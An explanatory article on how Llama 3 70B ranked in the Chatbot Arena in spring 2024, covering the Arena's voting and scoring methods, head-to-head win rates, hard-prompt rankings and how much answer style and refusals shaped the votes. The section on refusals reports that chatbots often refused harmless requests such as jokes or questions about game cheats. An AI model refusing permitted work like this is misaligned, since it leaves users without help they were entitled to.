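# Llama 3 70B's Chatbot Arena ranking in April 2024

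## What were Llama 3 70B and Chatbot Arena, and how did votes become a rank?

Llama 3 70B Instruct is a large language model that Meta released on 18 April 2024. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own machines. The strongest chatbots of that spring, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were closed models, which people could use only through their developers' own services. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The research group LMSYS started it in 2023 and used the votes to rank the models. Within days of its release, Llama 3 70B ranked close to the leading closed models, and many people took this as a sign that open models were catching up.

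According to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024), no other developer's model had beaten GPT-4 in the Arena for about a year until Claude 3 Opus took first place in late March 2024, and an updated GPT-4 Turbo had retaken the lead by 12 April. "It took that year for anyone else to catch up," the programmer Simon Willison wrote of GPT-4's long lead in *27th March 2024* (2024). Llama 3 came out six days after GPT-4 Turbo retook first place.

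### The model and its licence

The "70B" stands for 70 billion parameters. Meta (2024) describes two stages of training in its release post. In the first, pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across more than 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text. This dataset was seven times as large as Llama 2's and contained four times as much code. Meta trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Over 5% of the text was in more than 30 languages other than English, but Meta warned users not to expect the same performance in those languages as in English. Meta later wrote in a footnote to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) that it had intended the April models for use in English.

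Fifteen trillion tokens is a lot for models of this size. The "Chinchilla" rule, a common guide to using training compute efficiently, suggests about 200 billion for the smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Meta found that both models kept improving up to 15 trillion. A larger model could have reached the same quality with less training, but Meta accepted the extra training because smaller models are cheaper to run.

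The second stage, post-training, turned a text predictor into an assistant. Meta combined four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good example answers.
- Rejection sampling has the model write several answers to a prompt and keeps only the best for further training.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the model, in small steps, towards answers that score well on a measure of human preference.
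- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate score and works from pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less.

Meta credits PPO and DPO with large gains in reasoning and coding. It says the model could sometimes produce a correct chain of reasoning but could not select it over wrong ones until it was trained on preference data. Both methods train a model on people's rankings of answers, and an Arena vote is a ranking of two answers, so this training was close to what the Arena measures. Developers of closed models also train on such preferences, so this gave Llama 3 no obvious advantage over their models. But because the training and the Arena are so similar, a high Arena rank may not carry over to tests with fixed right answers.

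Meta called the release open source, but its terms were more restrictive than that phrase usually implies. The Meta Llama 3 Community License (Meta, 2024) let people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model worldwide without paying. Anyone who redistributed it had to include the licence and display "Built with Meta Llama 3". If they distributed a model built from it, that model's name had to begin with "Llama 3". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users on the release date needed separate permission. Users also had to follow Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, a list of prohibited uses.

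The restriction that mattered most to other developers was a ban on using the model or its output to improve any large language model outside the Llama 3 family. Meta dropped that ban three months later, as Mitchell (2024) showed by marking up the two texts in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open such releases are, notes that the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, does not recognise the Llama 3 licence, so "open-weight" is a safer term than "open-source".

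### What Meta compared it with

Meta had run its own test with human judges before the release. It wrote 1,800 prompts covering 12 uses, including coding, summarization, creative writing and asking for advice, and kept them from its own modelling teams so that nobody could tune the model to them. Annotators then compared Llama 3 70B's answers with those of Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's older, weaker GPT-3.5. Llama 3 beat all three, according to *Llama 3*, a page on the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy.

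GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are missing from that list. In the same post, Meta said its goal was open models "on par with the best proprietary models available today", and a comparison that leaves those models out cannot show whether Meta reached it. Meta had also chosen the prompts, the judges and the opponents. The Arena offered the comparison people wanted, in which outsiders asked their own questions and the opponents included the leading closed models. By early May, Llama 3 70B had met Claude 3 Opus in 1,959 battles and GPT-4 Turbo in 2,097, according to LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024).

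### One battle, step by step

The site was a year old when Llama 3 came out. Its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes from the first week. Virtualization Review (2024) reported the day after Llama 3's release that the site had passed 500,000 votes.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a single comparison, or battle, works. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both. The four voting buttons are A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

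Hiding the models' names is the main safeguard, since a voter who knew which answer came from GPT-4 might vote for its reputation. LMSYS counts only votes cast before the names appear. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the site's methods, explains that LMSYS also filters out conversations that name a model or its maker. Otherwise, a visitor could ask the model who built it.

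LMSYS asks voters to compare answers rather than score them out of ten because strangers do not share a scoring standard. Later evidence supports this choice because comparisons stayed more consistent than judgments of whether an answer was good enough. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models through 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so people were becoming harder to please. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

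The procedure does not check whether the preferred answer is correct. The voter writes the question and is the only judge of the answers. However, Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters. They also found that 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English, which suited a model that Meta had built for English.

### From votes to scores

A fair score must account for the strength of each model's opponents. Ranking models by win rate, the share of battles each one won, would make a model that mostly faced weak opponents look strong. The Arena's design creates this problem because the site deliberately pairs models of similar strength more often, since those battles have the least certain outcomes and an extra vote on them is most informative.

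LMSYS first used Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts a player's rating slightly after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits people, whose performance changes over time. In its post *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS explained that most language models do not change after release and that it had the full record of votes, so the order of the battles need not matter. It therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that calculates one fixed score per competitor from all the results at once. Older pages still call the result "Elo".

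The core of it is a single formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

Equal scores give 10^0, which is 1, and so a probability of one half. Suppose instead that A has 1200 points and B has 1100, the example in *GenAI Arena* (2024), a paper on a similar site for image and video models. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25; 10^−0.25 is about 0.56; and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. A 100-point lead therefore predicts that A wins about 64% of the time, or 16 battles for every 9 it loses. Small leads mean very little:

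| Lead in points | Predicted win rate (ties count as half a win) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable by minimizing a total penalty. Each battle adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to its result. If A leads by 100 points, the penalty is 0.45 when A wins and 1.02 when A loses. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and gives more weight to battles between pairs that the site rarely draws, so that common match-ups do not dominate the scores.

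The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. A score of 1200 has meaning only relative to the other scores in the same table.

The method also assumes that one number per model is enough. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if those two have never met. This lets the Arena rank models that have seldom faced each other, but it is a simplification. If voters prefer a model for jokes and reject it for algebra, its score will depend on the mix of jokes and algebra in visitors' prompts. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical model may not fit exactly, and they calculate the uncertainty of the scores in a way that stays valid when it does not. Even so, a single score cannot show how a model's strength varies by task.

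### From scores to ranks

Every score comes with a confidence interval, the range of scores that are plausible given the votes. Its width depends mostly on the number of votes. If two evenly matched models fight 2,000 battles with no ties, chance alone can move the observed win rate by about 2.2 percentage points either way, at the 95% level. At win rates near 50%, that equals about 15 points of score. A model's published score pools its battles against all opponents, so its interval is usually narrower, but gaps of a few points between neighbours in the table can easily be due to chance.

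For this reason LMSYS did not simply number the models from the top down in 2024. A model's rank was 1 plus the number of models that were statistically better, meaning that the whole of their interval lay above the whole of its own. Several models could share a rank. Three invented models show how this works, alongside the way the Arena reports the same scores today:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank by the 2024 rule | Raw rank now | Rank spread now |
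| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1250 | 1245 to 1255 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1244 | 1238 to 1250 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1236 | 1232 to 1240 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

B shares first place with A because their intervals overlap. C has the third-highest score but ranks second, since only A is clearly above it. The last two columns follow a method introduced in November 2025 by LMArena, the company that grew out of the project and is now called Arena. Each model now gets a unique rank by score, along with the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

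The 2024 rank is the same number as the best rank in today's spread. LMSYS chose this rule deliberately. Chiang and colleagues show that the rule makes it unlikely that any model's rank understates its performance, and they note that the opposite rule would be needed to guard against overstatement.

A newly released model can rank higher simply because it has fewer votes, which make its score less certain. Suppose C had the same score of 1236 but fewer votes, and so an interval from 1226 to 1246. Its interval would now overlap with A's, and C would share first place. LMSYS limited this effect by waiting until a model's rating had stabilised before listing it, under its published policy (LMSYS, 2024). But an interval shrinks only as votes come in, and in its first days on the leaderboard Llama 3 70B had far fewer votes than the older models around it.

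## How high did Llama 3 70B rank, and on which prompts?

Llama 3 70B entered the Arena's overall ranking in joint fifth place. Virtualization Review reported this on 19 April 2024, the day after the release, and noted that it was the only non-proprietary model in the top five. On 22 April, Willison (2024) wrote in *Options for accessing Llama 3 from the terminal using LLM* that it shared fifth place with Claude 3 Sonnet and Google's Gemini Pro, behind only Claude 3 Opus and some versions of GPT-4. Under the ranking rule at the time, fifth place meant that four models were clearly better.

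### The first board and the weeks after it

A copy of the leaderboard dated 20 April gives Llama 3 70B a score of 1198, based on only 2,754 votes. The later scores in this table come from a file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

| Model | 20 April | 26 April | 15 May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 1259 | 1257 | 1252 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1253 | 1251 | 1246 |
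| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1202 | 1202 | 1199 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1198 | 1207 | 1203 |
| Command R+ | 1193 | 1192 | 1189 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 1189 | 1189 | 1189 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1165 | 1165 | 1165 |

These are unofficial copies. Arena has since released its full leaderboard history as a public dataset, the official record to check them against. Four of the 20 April scores (1259, 1202, 1198 and 1189) also appear in a Hacker News thread from the same days, where modeless and other users argued about the result.

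Llama 3 70B had reached the level of the original GPT-4, but not of the GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI was offering by then. It scored 9 points above the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which predicts a win rate of about 51%, and 33 points above the June 2023 version. It scored 61 points below GPT-4 Turbo, which predicts a win rate of about 41%. Another open-weight model, Cohere's Command R+, had already passed one of the older GPT-4 versions earlier in April, as Willison noted in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*.

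Llama 3's score then rose slightly and stayed near that level. It was 1210 on 1 May and 1208 on 8 May in the Hugging Face file, and *A GPT of One's Own* (Eger, 2024) lists it as 1213 at the start of May. A later Hugging Face post put it at 1206, when its successor Llama 3.1 70B entered at 1244. Differences this small could be due to chance. The gap to first place changed much more, growing from about 50 points to 86 by 15 May, after OpenAI's GPT-4o entered at 1289.

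### A higher place among English prompts

Llama 3 ranked higher when the Arena counted only English conversations. LMSYS wrote on 8 May that it had risen "to the top of the English Chatbot Arena leaderboard". Visitors had to select the English ranking by hand, as modeless pointed out, and people comparing scores were often looking at different rankings. One user complained that Llama 3 had lost 23 points since an earlier screenshot. Someone replied that the user had opened the ranking for all languages. If so, the English score was about 1221.

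Another user in the thread called the model "awful" in Brazilian Portuguese because it answered Portuguese questions in English. That is one person's experience, but it fits Meta's warning about other languages. Ericsson (2024), in *llama/phi-3, scaling laws, and the benchmarking conundrum*, thought it fair to separate out English for a model trained mostly on English. Ericsson also wondered whether LMSYS should have waited a few days before publishing, so that the confidence intervals could settle. The intervals were wide, with a Hacker News user reporting +14/−15 points from the leaderboard.

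### Head to head with the leading models

LMSYS's post of 8 May reported Llama 3's win rate against each of five top models, excluding ties. The intervals and the last two columns below are calculated from the post's counts and the overall scores of 1 May.

| Opponent | Battles without ties | Win rate without ties | 95% interval | Win rate, ties as half | Prediction from overall scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
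| Claude 3 Opus | 1,328 | 51.3% | 48.6 to 54.0% | 50.9% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,620 | 50.1% | 47.6 to 52.5% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (January 2024) | 881 | 48.6% | 45.3 to 51.9% | 49.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (November 2023) | 349 | 50.7% | 45.5 to 56.0% | 50.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1,437 | 47.7% | 45.2 to 50.3% | 48.5% | 43.0% |

Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the win rate p, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. In the last row, p = 0.477 and n = 1,437, so the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The interval is 47.7% ± 2.6 points, which just includes 50%.

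All five intervals include 50%, so none of these results shows that Llama 3 was better or worse than its opponent. They do not show that it was equal either, since a true win rate of 46% against GPT-4 Turbo would also fit. Combining the five results gives a more precise estimate. Llama 3 won 2,783 of 5,615 untied battles, or 49.6%, give or take 1.3 points, so in this sample it was nearly level with the leading models as a group.

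### Why the overall score was lower

The last column of the table shows that Llama 3 did between 4 and 7 points better in every match-up than its overall score predicted. This gap is harder to explain, and LMSYS did not discuss it, so what follows is inference.

Noise in the early ratings explains a little of the gap between Llama 3 70B's predicted and observed win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Its rating deficit shrank from 61 points on the first board to 49 by 1 May, which raises the predicted win rate from 41% to 43%. The observed rate, counting ties as half a win, was 48.5%, and chance would move that by only about 1.8 percentage points either way.

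About a third of these battles were ties, which the overall scores count as half a win, pulling any win rate towards 50%. Leaving ties out of the prediction as well would put the expected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo below 43% and widen the gap.

Language looks like the best explanation. LMSYS labelled its chart of win rates by difficulty as English battles, but did not state the language for the head-to-head table. Suppose that table was also English-only and 77% of all battles were in English, as they were up to January. For Llama 3's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo to be 48.5% in English and 43% overall, it would have to be about 25% in other languages. That is very low, but not absurd for a model that sometimes replied in the wrong language. If the table covered all languages, this explanation fails.

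Giving each model a single score may also contribute. If Llama 3 matched the best models head-to-head but beat much weaker ones less often than they did, its score would be lower than theirs.

### Which prompts it won

LMSYS had Llama 3 70B sort the prompts into topics, then compared its win rates across them. The model did best on open-ended work such as brainstorming and writing, and worst on tasks such as mathematics and translation. The exception was data processing, which had the highest win rate but only 19 battles. Chance alone can move a rate from so few battles by more than 20 points, and LMSYS called the result inconclusive.

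To measure difficulty, LMSYS used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt against seven criteria and count how many it met:

- Specificity: it asks for a specific output.
- Domain knowledge: it covers one or more specific fields.
- Complexity: it has several levels of reasoning, components or variables.
- Problem-solving: the model has to work something out.
- Creativity: the problem needs a creative approach.
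- Technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct.
- Real-world application: it relates to practical use.

*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) gives examples of prompts scored on the same criteria. "Hello" meets none, "What is cake" meets one, and a request for a home-made hydroponic solution for lettuce, with the precise amount of each nutrient, meets six.

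As the count went up, Llama 3's win rate against the top three models fell from the high 50s to the low 40s in percent. The data came from 1,000 battles. If these were spread evenly over the eight possible counts, each count would have 125 battles and a margin of error of about 9 points. The individual values are therefore rough, but a fall of around 15 points is large enough to take seriously.

The count is also a crude measure because it treats creativity as another kind of difficulty, while Llama 3 did well on creative prompts. LMSYS dealt with this next by fitting a decision tree, which splits the battles in two by whichever yes-or-no criterion best separates high win rates from low ones, then splits each part again. The first split was on whether the prompt asked for a specific output. Among creative prompts that did not, such as "Write the first chapter of a novel", Llama 3 won around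 60% of battles against the top models.

Llama 3 70B was weak on closed reasoning questions with no practical use, such as equations and logic puzzles. One example was a riddle about how many ducks there are when two are in front of a duck and two behind. The riddle is no harder than writing a good first chapter, but it has a right answer, so an error is easier to spot. The tree suggests that how easily errors could be spotted mattered at least as much as difficulty.

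About 27% of battles in a sample of 3,500 counted as hard. Llama 3's even record against the leading models was therefore an average over the mix of questions visitors asked, and the model would have ranked lower if more of the questions had been technical.

### Rankings on hard prompts only

LMSYS also produced two rankings that kept only difficult prompts. One of these, the Hard Prompts category, which Li and colleagues introduced on 20 May, still used human votes but counted only prompts that met at least six of the seven criteria, about 20% of the total. Llama 3 70B labelled more than a million prompts against these criteria but did not judge the answers. Llama 3 70B had been ahead of Claude 3 Opus on the ordinary English board but fell behind it on hard English prompts. The smaller Llama 3 8B, which had scored comparably to the March 2023 GPT-4, fell much further.

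The other ranking, Arena-Hard, replaced the voters with a language model. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how LMSYS grouped 200,000 Arena queries into more than 4,000 topics, kept the 250 best-scoring topics, whose queries met at least six criteria on average, and drew two prompts from each. Every model answered the resulting 500 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each answer twice with one from the March 2023 GPT-4, with the order swapped the second time. A model's score is its win rate against that older GPT-4, which scores 50 by definition.

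| Model | Arena score, 26 April | Arena-Hard score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1257 | 82.6 | 80.8 to 84.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1251 | 60.4 | 57.1 to 62.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1207 | 41.1 | 38.6 to 43.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1202 | 46.8 | 44.7 to 49.0 |
| Command R+ | 1192 | 33.1 | 31.0 to 35.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1189 | 50.0 | fixed |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1181 | 41.5 | 38.7 to 44.0 |
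| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1165 | 37.9 | 35.7 to 39.9 |

Here Llama 3 was clearly behind the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which it had narrowly beaten in the Arena. It was level with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, and still beat Command R+, previously the best open-weight model.

The obvious weakness of this test is its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which LMSYS warned may favour answers from its own model family. When LMSYS used Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead, Opus's own score rose by 11 points, and several open-weight models gained as much or more, one of them 23 points. Llama 3's score of 41.1 could therefore be too low, but LMSYS did not publish its score under Opus. However, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts had 89% agreement with the Arena's English ranking, compared with 67% for Opus's.

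Llama 3 70B also trails leading models on tests that don't use votes, though the difference is smaller. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* gives it 121 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 126 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. On DTBench, a test of conceptual reasoning, it scored 54% and Opus scored 62%.

### Duplicate prompts and heavy voters

Repeated questions could have distorted the result, since many newcomers type the same greeting. LMSYS searched for near-identical prompts in Llama 3's battles with the top models and found that about 9% were duplicates. Removing them barely changed Llama 3's win rate, which stayed at 47.7% against GPT-4 Turbo and rose from 51.3% to 51.6% against Opus. The largest change was 1.4 points, against the November preview, which had the fewest battles. Later in May, LMSYS limited the most common prompts to 25 occurrences each across the whole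 Arena, which removed 8.6% of all votes.

The post contains several small errors. It gives the number of duplicates as 6,658 out of 7,327, or 91%, but 6,658 is presumably the number left after the duplicates were removed. It introduces the equation and the duck riddle as prompts that Llama 3 "won", although they illustrate what it was bad at. The captions of two tables give the period as 24 April to 1 May 2023, a year before the model existed. The text credits Llama 3 with more than 50,000 battles, but one of those tables lists 12,719. The table covers a single week, which may explain part of the difference, but LMSYS did not say so.

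Some people suspected the voters rather than the prompts. One user in the Hacker News thread blamed "open source zealots" with spare time. The 12,719 battles in the smaller count had 7,591 different voters. Half of them voted only once, and the most active cast 65 votes, or about 0.5% of the total. LMSYS also recalculated the win rate so that each voter counted equally. With ties counted as half a win, Llama 3's rate against all opponents went from 54.1% to 54.3%, and Opus's from 61.9% to 62.1%. A few obsessive fans therefore cannot have produced the ranking. These figures would not show whether many people had each voted once or twice for a model they recognised, but those people would have had to recognise it from its answers alone.

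## How much of the ranking came from style?

Llama 3 70B wrote unusually cheerful answers, and LMSYS tested whether this had won it votes. In its analysis of 8 May 2024, LMSYS recorded whether each answer contained an exclamation mark and had GPT-3.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for positivity, friendliness and conversational tone. It then compared the two answers in every battle, and Llama 3's generally scored higher on all four measures.

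A habit like this can raise a model's rank only if voters reward it, so LMSYS compared the battles Llama 3 won with those it lost. All four traits were more common in the wins, but the difference was fairly small, especially for positivity and friendliness. LMSYS did not conclude that tone had decided the result.

Two battles from the post show why it is hard to judge the effect of style by reading examples. Llama 3 opened with an exclamation in both but won only one. In that one, a visitor asked for an explanation of entropy using only words that start with "a" or "t". Llama 3 began with "What an intriguing inquiry!", in which three of the four words break the rule. GPT-4 Turbo also broke it, with its first word, and the voter chose Llama 3. In the other, a visitor wanted the name for the idea that you are right until proven wrong. The voter chose Claude 3 Opus, which calmly offered two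 candidates, over Llama 3, which offered four.

### Which traits marked Llama 3

LMSYS had chosen its four traits in advance. Five months later, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, let a program look for them. Their data were 1,678 battles between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, of which Llama 3 had won half. The program works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and lists the ways in which the answers differ. Each difference becomes a scale with two ends, such as "formal" and "friendly".
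2. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B itself, judge which answer in each battle is higher on each scale. Llama 3's answer gets 1 if it is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each judge sees the pair twice, in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.
3. The program drops any scale on which the judges barely agree, or on which the two sides' answers hardly differ on average.
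4. It uses the remaining scores to guess which model wrote which answer, then sends GPT-4o the battles it got wrong, to look for differences it missed.

A separate calculation uses the same scores to predict the vote. The two predictions show how recognisable Llama 3's style was and how much voters cared about it.

Llama 3's answers were more enthusiastic and funnier than its rivals'. They used more bold and italic text, gave more examples, and used the words "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. GPT-4 and Claude commented much more on ethics and on their own limitations. Arena voters tended to prefer humour, visual emphasis and less talk of ethics, all of which favoured Llama 3.

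After three rounds, the traits were enough to identify the model correctly in 80% of battles that the program had not seen before. Fans suspected of voting for Llama 3 could therefore often have recognised it without seeing its name if they paid attention, but the result does not show that anyone did.

The traits were much worse at predicting votes, getting about 60% right where chance is 50%. A list of ten traits that GPT-4o had written without seeing any of the battles did just as well. (The paper's abstract gives 61% for VibeCheck, but its results table gives 61.11% for the GPT-4o list.) As a cruder comparison, the next table uses Llama 3's win rates in the same data to show how often you would be right if you ignored the answers and always bet on the side that usually wins.

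| Prompts | Llama 3's win rate | Always betting on the usual winner | VibeCheck traits, one round | Ready-made list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50% | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| Science, mathematics and coding | 44% | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Writing and chat | 57% | 57% | 61% | 59% |

The margin of error is about 3 points in the first row and 5 to 6 points in the other two. On technical prompts, there is no sign that style helped predict the outcome beyond the fact that Llama 3 usually lost. On writing prompts, it may have helped a little. Across all prompts, the effect is real and not trivial by the Arena's standards, where a model needs a lead of about 70 points to win 60% of its battles.

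Voters' preferences also depended on the type of prompt. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning in writing but with losing in technical answers, where well-supported reasoning mattered most. This suggests that cheerfulness didn't simply charm voters, since it should then have helped in both.

Dunlap and colleagues think the traits explain some of the gap between Llama 3's high rank and its weaker results on conventional tests. They also warn that an accurate answer may seem more engaging just because it is clear, in which case its accuracy would explain the preference. Their judges also made mistakes. In one battle about which way a parabola opens, GPT-4 correctly answered left and Llama 3 answered down, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, rated Llama 3's answer as more technically accurate.

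### What a refusal costs

Llama 3's willingness to discuss sensitive subjects could have won it votes more directly, whenever its opponent declined to answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how voters treat refusals in 49,938 single-prompt Arena battles. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

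| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

The remaining answers attempted the task but included a disclaimer. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers. After Pasch controlled for the competing models and the length of both answers, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32.

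Voters were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. Refusals won 11% of battles when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt, and 7% when it had not. But 70% of ethical refusals were to prompts the tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer refusals also did better than curt ones.

These figures pool many models, so they allow only a rough estimate of how much Llama 3 gained. With ties counted as half a win, Pasch's figures imply that an ethical refusal lowers a model's win rate by about 35 percentage points in the battle where it occurs. If Claude 3 Opus had refused 3% more of the prompts than Llama 3 did, that would have raised Llama 3's win rate against it by about 1 point, or about 7 points of Arena score. For refusals to add 5 points to the win rate, Opus would have had to refuse about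 14% more of the prompts. That is a large gap given how rare refusals were overall, so refusals probably helped Llama 3 somewhat but are unlikely to account for its even record against Opus.

The estimate also assumes that Pasch's penalty is correct. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that Pasch makes no causal adjustment, since refused prompts differ from other prompts in ways the controls do not remove. Kireyev instead used chat logs rather than votes, and compared near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to continue the conversation, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. Leaving a chat is different from voting against an answer, so these results do not correct Pasch's figure, but they suggest that the effect of a refusal varies a good deal with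 the model and its users.

### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which recalculates the scores with length and formatting as separate influences on the vote. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B + style bonus) / 400))

The style bonus is positive when A's answer has more of what voters tend to reward, and negative when B's does. The computer estimates the size of the bonus and the models' scores together from the same votes. If a model wins mainly by writing long answers, the bonus accounts for part of its success and its score falls.

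The four features LMSYS used were length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It measured the difference between two answers on each feature as (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the answers' values, because a fixed difference matters more between short answers. A difference of 20 tokens gives −20/1,020, or about −0.02, if the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but −20/60, or about −0.33, if they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale so that it could compare their coefficients, which are the weights that the votes imply for each feature.

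| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length is the dominant style factor. Formatting seems to matter more when the analysis leaves out length, presumably because long answers also contain more lists and headings, so the effect of length is attributed to formatting.

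LMSYS did not convert these coefficients into points. If the common scale is the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gets a bonus of about 43 Arena points, which would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 56% if the two models were equally strong. A similar advantage in lists would be worth only about 5 points. For comparison, Llama 3 trailed Claude 3 Opus by 44 points in late April 2024.

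Adjusting for style changed some models' rankings substantially. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, dropped from 6th to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th overall, and from 14th to 7th on hard prompts. Of the five leading models that Llama 3 had matched in its first weeks, four gained places and one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell from 11th to 18th.

### Llama 3 70B after the adjustment

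Llama 3 70B is not among the twenty models in LMSYS's table of adjusted ranks, so the post does not show how the adjustment affected it. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an unofficial copy of the leaderboard in a chat application's documentation, lists its ranks with and without style control for 25 June 2025. By then, many newer models ranked above every model from spring 2024.

| Model | Score | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control | Places gained |
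| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1274 | 69 | 53 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1265 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1224 | 98 | 93 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1218 | 103 | 92 | 11 |
| Command R+ | 1207 | 108 | 101 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1204 | 110 | 89 | 21 |

All six models gained places with style control, probably because many of the newer models around them wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. Llama 3 gained the fewest. It went from 12 places above the original GPT-4 to 4 places below it. Its lead over Claude 3 Sonnet also disappeared, although one place between them means little. The gap to Claude 3 Opus grew from 22 places to 39. A copy that Cherry AI made on 12 June shows the same pattern, with Llama 3 gaining 5 places and Opus 24.

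This is the most direct evidence that style helped Llama 3 70B in the Arena, and it suggests that the help was moderate. After the adjustment for style, Llama 3 still ranked close to the original GPT-4 and above Command R+. But it ranked ahead of the original GPT-4, the result that had impressed people in April 2024, only when length and formatting counted in its favour. The copy gives only adjusted ranks, not adjusted scores, and it pools more than a year of votes in all languages. An English-only ranking from the first weeks might have changed by more or by less.

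### Emoji, tone and Llama 4 Maverick

Style control does not account for tone, the trait that LMSYS had first noticed in Llama 3. In 2025, Arena added tone in a new version called sentiment control, which also counts emoji. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to sort each chatbot's tone into five classes from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except plain negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the insults.

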